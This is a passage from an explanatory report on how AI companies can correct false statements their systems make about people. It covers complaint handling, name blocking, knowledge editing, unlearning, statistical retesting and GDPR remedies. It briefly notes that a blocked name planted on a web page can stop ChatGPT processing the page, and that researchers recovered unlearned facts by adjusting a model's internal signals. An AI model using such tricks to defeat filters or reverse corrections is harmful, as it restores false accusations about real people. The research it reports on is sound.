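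The only response was an email on 24 September, which didn't identify which of the 20 reports it was about, address the harmful answers or offer any next step. The Center counted it as a response to one report and the other 19 as unanswered. Brandstätter (2025) covered the findings for the news service MLex on 30 October in *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*. OpenAI does not appear to have responded to the findings publicly.

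The result is worrying, but 19 out of 20 is not a reliable failure rate. All the reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have merged them into a single case and sent a single reply. The researchers also measured only replies, and didn't check whether the model would still give the same harmful answers after the two weeks. Even so, someone in the girl's position would not have known what had happened to most of their reports, and OpenAI now tells people that they should get a receipt for each one.

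Complaints about false statements might fare worse, because reviewers can recognise instructions for self-harm by reading them but can't tell from an answer alone whether a named man was ever convicted. But they might fare better if the form sends legal complaints to different staff, who may be more careful about replying.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether false statements about real people return after being reported through an AI company's forms. The closest comparison comes from social media, where the German organisation HateAid followed reports of illegal content on large platforms, including YouTube, Facebook and X. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the European Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites its results. Even after HateAid had used every available remedy, the platforms removed only 57% of the reported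 content during the project. HateAid's challenges to refusals through the platforms' internal complaint systems succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024 and only 7.2% in 2025.

These platforms had an easier task than an AI company, since they could delete a post with fixed content. They were already under pressure over how they handled reports. Das NETTZ (2025) notes that the Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly over its reporting mechanisms for Facebook and Instagram.

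### The BBC's complaint to Apple

In December 2024 Apple brought to the UK an iPhone feature that uses AI to summarise notifications. Within days, it showed some readers a summary under the BBC's name with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, arrested over the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC contacted Apple to get the problem fixed. The software developer Willison (2024) wrote about the false alert on 14 December and noted that an AI model on the phone itself seemed to produce these summaries.

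Apple didn't respond to the BBC until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. By then, its summaries of BBC alerts contained new errors. On 3 January 2025, they said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when the contest had only just begun, and made a false claim about the private life of the tennis player Rafael Nadal. Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025) reported on 7 January that Apple would update the feature in the coming weeks. The update would make it clearer that AI had written the summaries, but this would not have prevented the errors.

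Publishers and press groups said this was not enough. On 16 January Apple announced that it would suspend the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reports that the change reached a test version for developers first and that other users would get it later. The suspension came about five weeks after the complaint.

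The BBC won only a pause of about six months and a warning label. The summaries returned for news apps in a test version in July 2025, with a warning in red that they might change a headline's meaning, according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* confirms their return in iOS 26, and heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reports more strange summaries since then.

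The BBC had several advantages that a solar contractor or a private individual lacks. It could prove the error in seconds by showing the original headline beside the summary. The New York Times, Sky News and the Washington Post had reportedly suffered similar errors, so Apple faced a problem with the news industry as well as with the BBC. The BBC could also tell its large audience about the error. Apple could respond easily, because the summaries were optional and it could switch them off for one group of apps. Google is unlikely to switch off AI Overviews over one contractor's complaint.

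US senator Marsha Blackburn got an even faster result after writing to Google in autumn 2025 that its AI model Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Law4Startups reports that Google said it had never meant Gemma to be a chatbot for consumers, and that developers could still use the model through other software. Briefly's *Defamation flap sees Google yank Gemma from AI Studio* notes that Google didn't explicitly give a reason for the withdrawal, which also followed a lawsuit by Robby Starbuck. According to the AI Incident Database, the earliest false statements that Starbuck attributes to Google's systems date from 2023, about two years before he sued.

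Google sometimes replies to public criticism. After someone complained on X about an AI Overview, the company answered there that its teams were looking into it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* calls such replies rare.

These cases suggest that companies can act within days or weeks when an error embarrasses them. They don't show how ordinary complaints turn out, because a private person's complaint doesn't usually make the news, whether the company fixes the problem or ignores it.

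Publicity can also spread a false accusation against the person complaining. The BBC didn't face this risk because the false alert was about Mangione. Someone whom a chatbot has falsely called a sex offender would have to put their name next to that claim in a newspaper. It may be safer to complain through a trade association, a consumer group or an elected representative, who can collect similar complaints and approach the company without naming the people harmed.

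## What a company can change after a complaint, and how to test it

To correct a false statement by an AI system, a company must change whatever leads the system to produce it, because there is no page to edit as there is with a newspaper article. The company can change the material the model works from, the answer before it reaches the reader, or the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which word comes next. The first two changes are quick but often cover only one product. Changing the weights is slower and can make other answers worse.

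Companies don't seem to publish how long each fix takes, so the times below are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Fix | What it does | Likely time | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name or topic | Stops every answer that matches | Hours | It hides true information and affects namesakes |
| Filtering outputs | Checks each answer for the reported claim | Hours to days | It misses new wording or stops a true statement |
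| Excluding or re-ranking a web source | Makes the system's search ignore a page or use it less | Hours to days | Another page repeats the claim, or the page was right all along |
| Adding an instruction or a correct fact | Gives the model extra text along with the question | Hours to days | The system doesn't recognise that the question is relevant |
| Editing or removing knowledge | Changes some of the weights | Days to weeks, with testing | The claim returns in other words, and nearby facts suffer |
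| Retraining | Builds a new model from different data | Weeks to months | It costs too much for one complaint, and the new model may make the same guess |

### The names ChatGPT refused to write

Around the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media reported that if a prompt contained the name, the chatbot showed an error message and ended the chat. Asking it to read "reyam divad" backwards had the same result.

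Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five more names that did this. Two belonged to people who had complained about false accusations: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. Hood's name began causing errors about a month after he threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about how to get personal data deleted from ChatGPT. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor, had not asked for a block and didn't know why there was one. Nobody seems to have found the reason for the fifth name, David Faber.

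According to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted the block on the name within days. The company would not say whether the name was connected to a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023 at 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the professor's name as an alias, which led to frozen payments and disrupted travel for the professor until his death.

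A block on a name affects everyone who shares it. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that one user set their name to David Mayer and found that ChatGPT would not acknowledge it. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, gives the example of a teacher who wants ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a David Mayer. It adds that anyone could put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from processing the page.

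Blocking a name also harms the person or firm concerned. Turley told The New York Times that it was chilling to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased". If Google blocked every answer that mentioned Wolf River Electric, the false claim about a lawsuit would disappear, but customers looking for a solar installer would no longer see the firm's name in those answers.

However, Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps and not the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A false claim about Hood could therefore still have appeared in those products.

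OpenAI had described the same all-or-nothing choice when it refused to correct the birthday of the public figure whom noyb represented. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI could block prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. This does not settle whether such a block satisfies data protection law.

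### Fixes that leave the model unchanged

Blocking particular searches does less harm than blocking a name, but people can easily get around the block by accident. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews on liver blood tests gave normal ranges without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Google removed the Overviews for two questions about normal ranges, though it said its clinicians had found that many of the answers were not inaccurate. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that reworded searches such as "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still produced an Overview. Hours later they no longer did, according to the news site Storyboard18, but Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

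An output filter checks the answer instead of the question. It compares each draft with a list of reported claims, then stops or rewrites any draft that matches. Matching exact wording is unreliable, because a filter for one of Wolf River's two saved versions of the accusation would miss the other. Another AI model can compare meanings, but it also makes mistakes. It has to distinguish an accusation from a denial, or it will stop an accurate answer saying that nobody sued the firm.

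Excluding a web page helps when the page contains the error. In cases like Wolf River's, the cited pages were correct, so excluding them would only leave the system to write from its other material.

Adding a correct fact is the only quick fix that can replace the error with the truth. Google could, for example, store a note that the attorney general did not sue Wolf River, and give it to the model with every relevant question. Relevant questions are easy to recognise when they include the firm's name, but harder when they ask, for instance, which solar companies in Minnesota have been sued. The model may also misread the note, as it may a web page.

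### Editing a fact in the weights

Knowledge editing is meant to change one fact in a model without affecting the rest. In the most common approach, which dates from 2022, researchers first find the part of the question that most affects the answer, often the end of a person's name. They then find the layer where changing the model's internal signal for that part affects the answer most. Finally, they calculate a small change to that layer's weights so that the name leads to the new answer.

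Earlier tests mostly checked whether the edited model gave the new answer, and success rates looked excellent. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, also tested sentences with the opposite meaning. They applied nine recent methods to two open models, making 2,000 edits from each of four standard sets of facts. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English.

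On one dataset, the edited Llama model gave the new answer 96% to 98% of the time, depending on the method. When the researchers added "not" to the end of the sentence, it still gave the new answer 67% to 77% of the time. This error was much rarer on another dataset, at 4% to 8%, though the edits also worked less often there.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers edited the model with negative statements, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, and then gave it the sentence without the negation to complete. Llama gave the answer they had just denied in 34% to 92% of cases, depending on the method and the set of facts. This result is more worrying for someone who has been falsely accused, because most corrections of false accusations are negative statements. An edit saying that a contractor was not sued might strengthen the link between the contractor and the lawsuit, although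 nobody seems to have tested this on real accusations.

The models' answers also sometimes contradicted the edits. After edits with a method called MEMIT, the other model, Qwen, gave the new answer 93% of the time on the first set, but it answered "true" only 37% of the time when the researchers asked whether the same statements were true or false.

Companies often train a model further to adapt it to new tasks, a step called fine-tuning, which can undo an edit. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. In one version of Llama 2, 93% of 1,000 edits worked at first. A light form of fine-tuning on common-sense questions reduced this to 50%, and full fine-tuning to 24%. In another model, GPT-J, edited with a different method, full fine-tuning reduced the figure only from 99.1% to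 98.7%. These are old models, and the results vary too much to predict what would happen in a current one. A company that relies on edits should retest each one after every update.

### Making a model unlearn

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned something. An early method for language models, from 2023, reversed the training process to push the model away from the unwanted answer. It is now used mainly as a baseline. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) compared methods on three models and found that the 2023 method reduced the general usefulness score to zero in all three. Newer methods add examples that the model must still get right, or train it to reply that it doesn't know.

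Whether a fact has gone depends heavily on how someone asks for it. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, took 25 facts on each of four topics, including the Challenger space shuttle disaster. For each fact they wrote three questions:

- A direct question asks how many seconds after lift-off Challenger broke apart.
- A reversed question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was.
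- An indirect question asks about "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle.

Researchers expanded each question into 15 versions and counted a fact as forgotten only if no version revealed it. In one test, a small Llama model that had unlearned the Challenger facts with a method called RMU still revealed 4% of them in response to direct questions. Adding the indirect questions raised this to 80%, and the reversed questions revealed every fact.

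Unlearning also damaged the model's knowledge of related facts. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 44% of questions about other facts to do with the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Afterwards, it answered at most 16% correctly with any of the six methods in that test. Some methods also led models to invent claims, so unlearning could replace one false accusation with another. When asked about a 2007 incident in Britney Spears's life, two of the models invented sexual scandals instead of giving the fact they had unlearned.

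Better training examples helped most methods. The researchers' own method, JensUn++, worked best. It trains the model to reply that it can't verify the information. After they removed all four topics one by one, the model still revealed about 3% of the facts under the worst-case questioning. Its accuracy on other questions fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Asking in French or Spanish, or using deliberate tricks, drew out almost no additional facts. The largest model they tested had about 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading chatbots probably have.

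Other methods often fail when the question is in a language other than the one used for unlearning. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught the Qwen model facts about 200 fictional authors in English, Chinese and Russian, then made it unlearn two of them in English. They scored how well its answers about those two matched the facts, from 0 to 100. The English score fell by 93 points, but the Chinese score fell by 9 and the Russian by 4. When the model unlearned the two authors in all three languages, the scores fell by 85 to 96 points.

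Lizzo and Heck found that a model that had unlearned facts in English also passed the test in Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi script. Their earlier paper, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), reports that forgetting often spreads at least partly to other languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that it spread little, except between similar languages such as English and French. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), in its review of earlier work, also describes the spread as often incomplete and uneven. A company should therefore apply and test a fix in every language in which people are likely to ask about the person or firm.

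Later training on harmless data can also bring unlearned facts back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn ten fictional authors and then trained it on other questions. Training on questions about the same authors' birthplaces or jobs restored few of the forgotten names. Training on questions asking for other authors' full names, worded like the unlearned questions, restored many more. Rewording the unwanted material in varied ways before unlearning reduced the problem.

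These experiments removed facts that the models had learned. When a model makes a false statement about a private person, it is often guessing because it lacks the facts, so there may be nothing to remove. Training the model to say that it can't verify the information looks more promising in such cases, but it could also stop the model from giving correct information about the person.

Retraining may not fix the error either. Leaving out the text that contained the error stops a new model from learning the error from that text, but if the training data still includes little about a small contractor, the model may produce the same error. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) write in *FAME* that retraining often costs millions of dollars and takes weeks of computation. A company is unlikely to retrain a model for one complaint, though it can leave the text out when it trains its next one.

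### Testing whether the error has gone

An answer without the error is encouraging after a fix, but the error may only have become rarer. The more answers someone checks without finding it, the less common it is likely to be.

Suppose the error still appears in a share p of answers. The chance that one answer is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

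(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true error rate were higher than this, n clean answers in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Clean answers, with no errors | Upper bound (3 ÷ n) | Exact upper bound | Possible repeats in 10,000 queries, by the 3 ÷ n rule |
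|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 1,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 |

If the company runs 100 test queries and none of the answers contains the error, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. There could still be up to about 300 repeats if people make 10,000 such queries. If one of the 100 answers contains the error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7%, and the company knows that the error can still appear.

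A smaller test can show that a fix had some effect. If the error appeared in 30% of answers before the fix, 20 clean answers in a row would have a 0.08% chance if the fix had done nothing. The company should therefore run the same queries before and after the fix.

The rule assumes that the answers are independent. If a search engine stores an answer and shows it 100 times, the tester has seen only one answer. Similarly, if the tester tries ten wordings ten times each and whether the error appears depends only on the wording, the 100 answers include only ten independent ones, so the upper bound is about 26%, not 3%. Using many wordings on different days, in new chats and from different accounts makes the answers more independent.

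The test queries must also resemble what people ask. If one in ten searches for a firm includes the word "lawsuit" and half of those searches produce the error, the overall error rate is 5%, but a test that uses only the firm's name could miss the error every time. Repeating the exact query from the complaint is even less informative, because the company may have blocked only that query.

The company can draw realistic queries from its logs, while an outsider can use search suggestions and questions from customers. For Wolf River, the set should include the name alone, the name with "lawsuit", and the reversed question of which Minnesota solar firms the attorney general has sued. Each type of query needs its own bound. If all 300 answers are clean but only 50 of the queries were reversed, the bound is 1% for the whole set and about 6% for the reversed questions.

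Lizzo and Heck propose three levels of testing: the original questions, the same questions in other words or languages, and deliberate attempts to extract the information. The second level matters most for a false accusation, since ordinary readers will vary their wording but rarely try to trick the system. A company should add the third if competitors or hostile users are likely to try to extract the information.

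The checker can also miss errors. If the checker notices only 80% of them, the upper bound on the error rate after 100 apparently clean answers rises from 3% to 3.75% (3% ÷ 0.8). To miss fewer, the checker should look for the accusation in any wording. The company should also test whether the fix has damaged other answers by asking about the firm's real services, people with similar names and the lawsuit that did take place.

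A test result applies only to the system as it was when tested. A new model, new search results or further training can bring the error back, so the company should repeat the test after each major update. A court might also not accept a changed text as proof that the risk of repetition has ended.

### Downloaded copies and earlier readers

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies on other people's computers, because they run without any connection to the developer, who may not know who has them. The people who run old copies have to find out about a corrected version and choose to install it. Many will have fine-tuned and renamed their copies and would need to repeat that work on the corrected version, and Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning can undo an edit.

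Anyone with the model's files may also be able to reverse the correction. Xiang and colleagues recovered about half of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Google's Gemma by adjusting the models' internal signals while they produced an answer. They calculated the adjustment using data on other authors, so they didn't need the unlearned facts. The unlearning had mostly suppressed the facts without erasing them.

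A correction also does not reach people who have already read the error, because the old answer stays in their chat histories, screenshots and forwarded messages. If a reader has repeated the claim on a public forum, as a Reddit user did with a claim about Wolf River, an AI system with web search may find the post and cite it as a source. Wolf River would need to ask for that post to be removed as well, because the post could bring the error back even after Google had fixed its own system.

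## Using data protection rights

If a company can fix an AI error but refuses, an individual in the EU can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU law on personal data. The GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in any of these countries. A person can ask for a correction without having an account with the company or proving a loss.

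Personal data means any information about an identifiable living person. The information doesn't have to be true, so a false claim that a named man killed his children is personal data. The duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For an answer in ChatGPT, the controller is normally OpenAI. For a refused loan, it is usually the bank, and sometimes also the firm that supplied the credit score.

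### What an individual can demand

| Right | What the person can ask for | Where it may fall short for an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the data, its source if known, and who received it | The company may be unable to search its training data by person |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data without undue delay | The company may answer that it can only block the data |
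| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion, for example of data that the company uses unlawfully | There are exceptions for free expression and legal claims |
| Restriction (Article 18) | A stop to most uses of the data while the company checks a disputed fact | It ends once the company has checked |
| Notice to recipients (Article 19) | A message about the change to everyone who received the data | The company can refuse if this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

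Restriction suits someone who needs an accusation to stop quickly. While the company checks the disputed data, it may store the data but generally may not use it, and it must tell the person before using it again. For a chatbot, this would probably mean temporarily blocking the claim.

The GDPR's duty to notify recipients of corrections is its closest equivalent to a duty to tell earlier readers that a statement was false. Nobody seems to have tested whether searching chat logs for those readers would count as disproportionate effort, which would remove the duty to notify them.

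In a 2022 case about Google's search results, the EU Court of Justice ruled that someone who wants a link removed must provide the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, but doesn't need to win a case against the website first. If the evidence shows that the content is manifestly inaccurate, Google must remove the link. The same approach would suit AI answers, but the Court does not appear to have applied it to them yet.

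A person can invoke all five rights in one letter. Someone whom ChatGPT has falsely called a convicted criminal should ask OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from making that claim, and should give the correct information. Asking only to "remove my data" could lead OpenAI to block everything about them.

The company must reply within one month of receiving the request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or if it has received many requests, but it must tell the person about the delay and the reasons for it within the first month. If a request arrives on 10 January, the answer is due by 10 February, or by 10 April with the extension. A company that refuses has one month to give its reasons and explain how to complain to an authority or go to court. It can't charge for any of this unless the request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

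### After a refusal

The person can complain to the data protection authority where they live, where they work or where the breach took place. Complaining is free and doesn't require a lawyer. The authority can order the company to correct or erase data or to stop using it. It can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but it can't award compensation.

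The local authority often has to pass the case on. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office takes the lead in cross-border cases. For OpenAI, this has been Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) since 15 February 2024. A local authority can normally keep a case that affects people only in its own country, such as a complaint about a local bank. It can also take temporary measures if someone's rights need urgent protection.

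A person can sue the company in the country where they live, whether or not they have complained to an authority. A court there doesn't have to hand the case to Ireland. It can award compensation for financial loss and for non-material damage such as distress. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the person must prove that a breach of the GDPR caused them some damage. The damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

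If an authority does not deal with a complaint, or gives no news of it for three months, the person can take the authority to court. In practice a complaint can last much longer than that. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) shows how long one simple case against OpenAI took:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June 2023 | Someone asks OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training, among other things |
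| 4 October 2023 | Unhappy with the answer, they complain to the Dutch authority |
| 2 April 2024 | The Dutch authority passes the complaint to Ireland |
| 25 September 2024 | The DPC writes to OpenAI about it |
| 16 October 2024 | OpenAI sends the person a copy of the data it holds and more information about training |
| 9 May 2025 | The DPC records the complaint as resolved |

Almost a year passed before the DPC asked OpenAI to reply, and OpenAI then took three weeks. The person wrote the next day that they were still dissatisfied. OpenAI then explained that it doesn't link its training data to particular people and has no index like a search engine's. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had not found this person's. Such a search would miss a sentence that mentions someone only by name. OpenAI also promised to filter the person's verified data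 out of future training.

The DPC asked the person to say if they were still unhappy, received no answer and treated the complaint as withdrawn. Anyone who wants a decision should therefore reply to every letter from the authority, even if only to repeat that the company has not solved the problem.

### Does the duty of accuracy cover generated text?

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose it is used for. This duty is easy to apply to a bank's customer file, but a chatbot's false statement may not exist anywhere until the chatbot writes it.

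The privacy group noyb argues that this makes no difference. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf said in 2024 that a system that can't produce accurate results should not generate data about individuals. According to heise online, the group also rejects the idea that a small warning under the chat box releases OpenAI from the duty.

OpenAI has defended itself on technical and legal grounds. It told the public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong that it could block information about him but not correct it. It told the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, that people should not rely on ChatGPT as a source of accurate information and that no language model can be accurate all the time. If ChatGPT's purpose is to produce plausible text, a wrong birthday may not count as inaccurate for that purpose.

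However, the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that OpenAI gave a different answer in November 2023. The company wrote that it corrected inaccuracies where possible, for example by fine-tuning the model, and kept the personal information out of answers only if correction was not enough. Both statements could be true if correction works for some facts and not others, but OpenAI would then need to explain why it couldn't correct a birthday.

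Another argument is that a language model contains no personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took this view in a July 2024 discussion paper, reasoning that a model stores fragments of words and the numerical relations between them, not records about people. On this view, nobody could demand a change to the model itself under data protection law. But the commissioner accepted that people have rights over what a system built on the model writes about them.

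The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, did not accept this as a general rule. In a December 2024 opinion, it wrote that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, whether by deliberate attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant. Authorities must check this for each model. The opinion is less helpful for invented claims because it deals mainly with data that was in the training text.

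An EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT had dealt with accuracy more directly in May 2024. According to the Garante's summary, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI's purpose was to train a model and not necessarily to give accurate information. But it thought users would take the answers as true, so OpenAI had to warn them clearly about how unreliable the answers are. The warning did not release OpenAI from the duty of accuracy.

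A person's complaint is strongest when it is about the AI's answer rather than the model. Generating a sentence about a named person uses their personal data, whatever the model's weights contain, and the chat log then stores that sentence. It is much less clear what counts as a reasonable step to correct the error. No authority or EU court appears to have decided whether blocking the person's name is enough.

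### noyb's two complaints

noyb filed the birthday complaint with the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024. It asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, to order a full answer to the man's access request, to make OpenAI comply with the GDPR and to impose a fine. The case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May. In June OpenAI sent the man a reply to his access request, which noyb considered incomplete.

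In September 2024 the Austrian authority concluded that it could not decide the case alone. A complaint-handling unit at the Irish DPC has had the case since 20 January 2025. No decision appears to have followed by early December 2026, 31 months after the complaint was filed.

The second complaint is about a far more serious error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to the full complaint by noyb (2025), the answer also got his home town and the number and sex of his children right, and the age gap it gave between the two boys was close to the real one. These details could make the story more believable to someone who knew him.

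Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". On 20 March 2025 noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian authority. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for restriction during the investigation and notice to everyone who had received the output, and suggested a fine.

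By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. heise online reports that noyb suspected the data behind the story was still in the model. That is possible, though the model may have produced the story without any such data. The original conversation was still available when noyb filed the complaint.

noyb tried to keep this case out of Ireland. It named only OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office had no real say over the model. It had found just 22 people on LinkedIn who worked for OpenAI there, most of them in sales or customer support. The attempt failed, as the DPC had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025. That is the last entry in the noyb case log, which still lists the complaint as pending. It is now 20 months old.

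The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik filed a similar complaint in Poland before either of these, in August 2023. ChatGPT had written a biography of him full of errors, and OpenAI had refused to correct them. CPO Magazine reported that the Polish authority had opened an investigation and warned that it would be slow. More than three years after the complaint, no outcome seems to have been published.

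These delays may be shorter for future complaints. An EU regulation adopted in late 2025 gives authorities 15 months for a normal cross-border investigation, with extensions for complex cases, but the limit applies only from April 2027.

### Italy's annulled fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted much faster when OpenAI had no recognised EU office. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop using the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met certain conditions. One was a tool through which anyone in Italy, including people who didn't use ChatGPT, could have inaccurate data corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible.

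OpenAI replied on 28 April that people could now use a form to object to the use of their data or ask for its erasure. It was still researching how to correct data, but would accept correction requests through the same form or by email. The Garante had obtained this complaint channel for outsiders in about four weeks.

The Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. News reports often linked the fine to ChatGPT's handling of personal data in general, but no part of it was for false statements:

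- €9 million was for training the model without first identifying a legal basis, telling people too little about it and failing to check users' ages.
- €5.68 million was for not running an information campaign as ordered.
- €320,000 was for failing to report a data breach to the Garante.

The Garante had also accused OpenAI of breaching the duty of accuracy. It treated this as a continuing breach and sent that part of the case to Ireland without deciding it.

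On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision. Its only ground was that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante had started its proceedings lawfully in January 2024, but Ireland became the lead authority in February and the Garante did not issue the fine until November. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which an unfinished case moves to the new lead authority.

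The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024. The judge found no legal basis for treating finished and continuing breaches differently. That distinction would also force a court to examine a breach in detail before knowing which authority could act. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Lawyers disagree about what happens next. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, presumes that the DPC will take up the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish office. If Ireland cannot, a company could escape fines for its launch by opening an EU office before the authorities finish their work.

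This gap should matter less for false statements. The Garante treated them as a breach still under way when OpenAI's Irish office gained recognition, so the DPC should be able to act under either view. But the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine in this field and "zero survivors", so a person who complains today has no decision in force to show OpenAI what a refusal might cost.

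### Contesting an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bans decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly serious way, such as the refusal of a loan. These decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, a law permits them or the person has given explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person has the right to have a human review the case, to give their own view and to contest the result. A law that permits such decisions must also include suitable safeguards.

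Companies often answer that a human made the final decision. The Court of Justice limited this defence in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it had used and how. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, refused to disclose how it weighted the factors and argued that the decision was the bank's.

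The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have no remedy against either company, because the bank doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency says it decided nothing. The same reasoning could apply to software that scores job applicants, if employers rarely depart from the score. Article 22 probably doesn't apply if a recruiter reads every application and often disagrees with the software.

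In February 2025 the Court explained how much a company must reveal. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the person was entitled to know which of their data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how, in terms they could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company did not have to hand over its whole algorithm. It could, for example, explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

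Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the details were a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company must show the disputed information to the authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An applicant who is told only that a model is confidential can therefore ask the authority to examine how it works. But this can take years. An Austrian court had found the company's explanation inadequate in 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled.

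Rectification is more useful once someone knows which data affected a decision. If a lender attributed a namesake's unpaid debt to them, they can have the record corrected and ask for a new decision. A score is harder to challenge as inaccurate when all the data behind it is right, because the score is a prediction. The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems.

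### Pending changes in the EU and current UK rules

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes are not yet law, so the rights described here still apply. The proposal would not change the text on rectification, erasure, restriction and notice, but three of its changes could affect people harmed by AI errors.

One proposed change would let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might accuse someone collecting evidence for a defamation case of such abuse. Under the current rules, people don't have to give a reason for a first request, and the Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that a patient could use one to prepare a claim against a dentist.

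The proposal would also make it easier to justify automated decisions under a contract. A bank could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision, but the customer could still ask for a human to review the decision.

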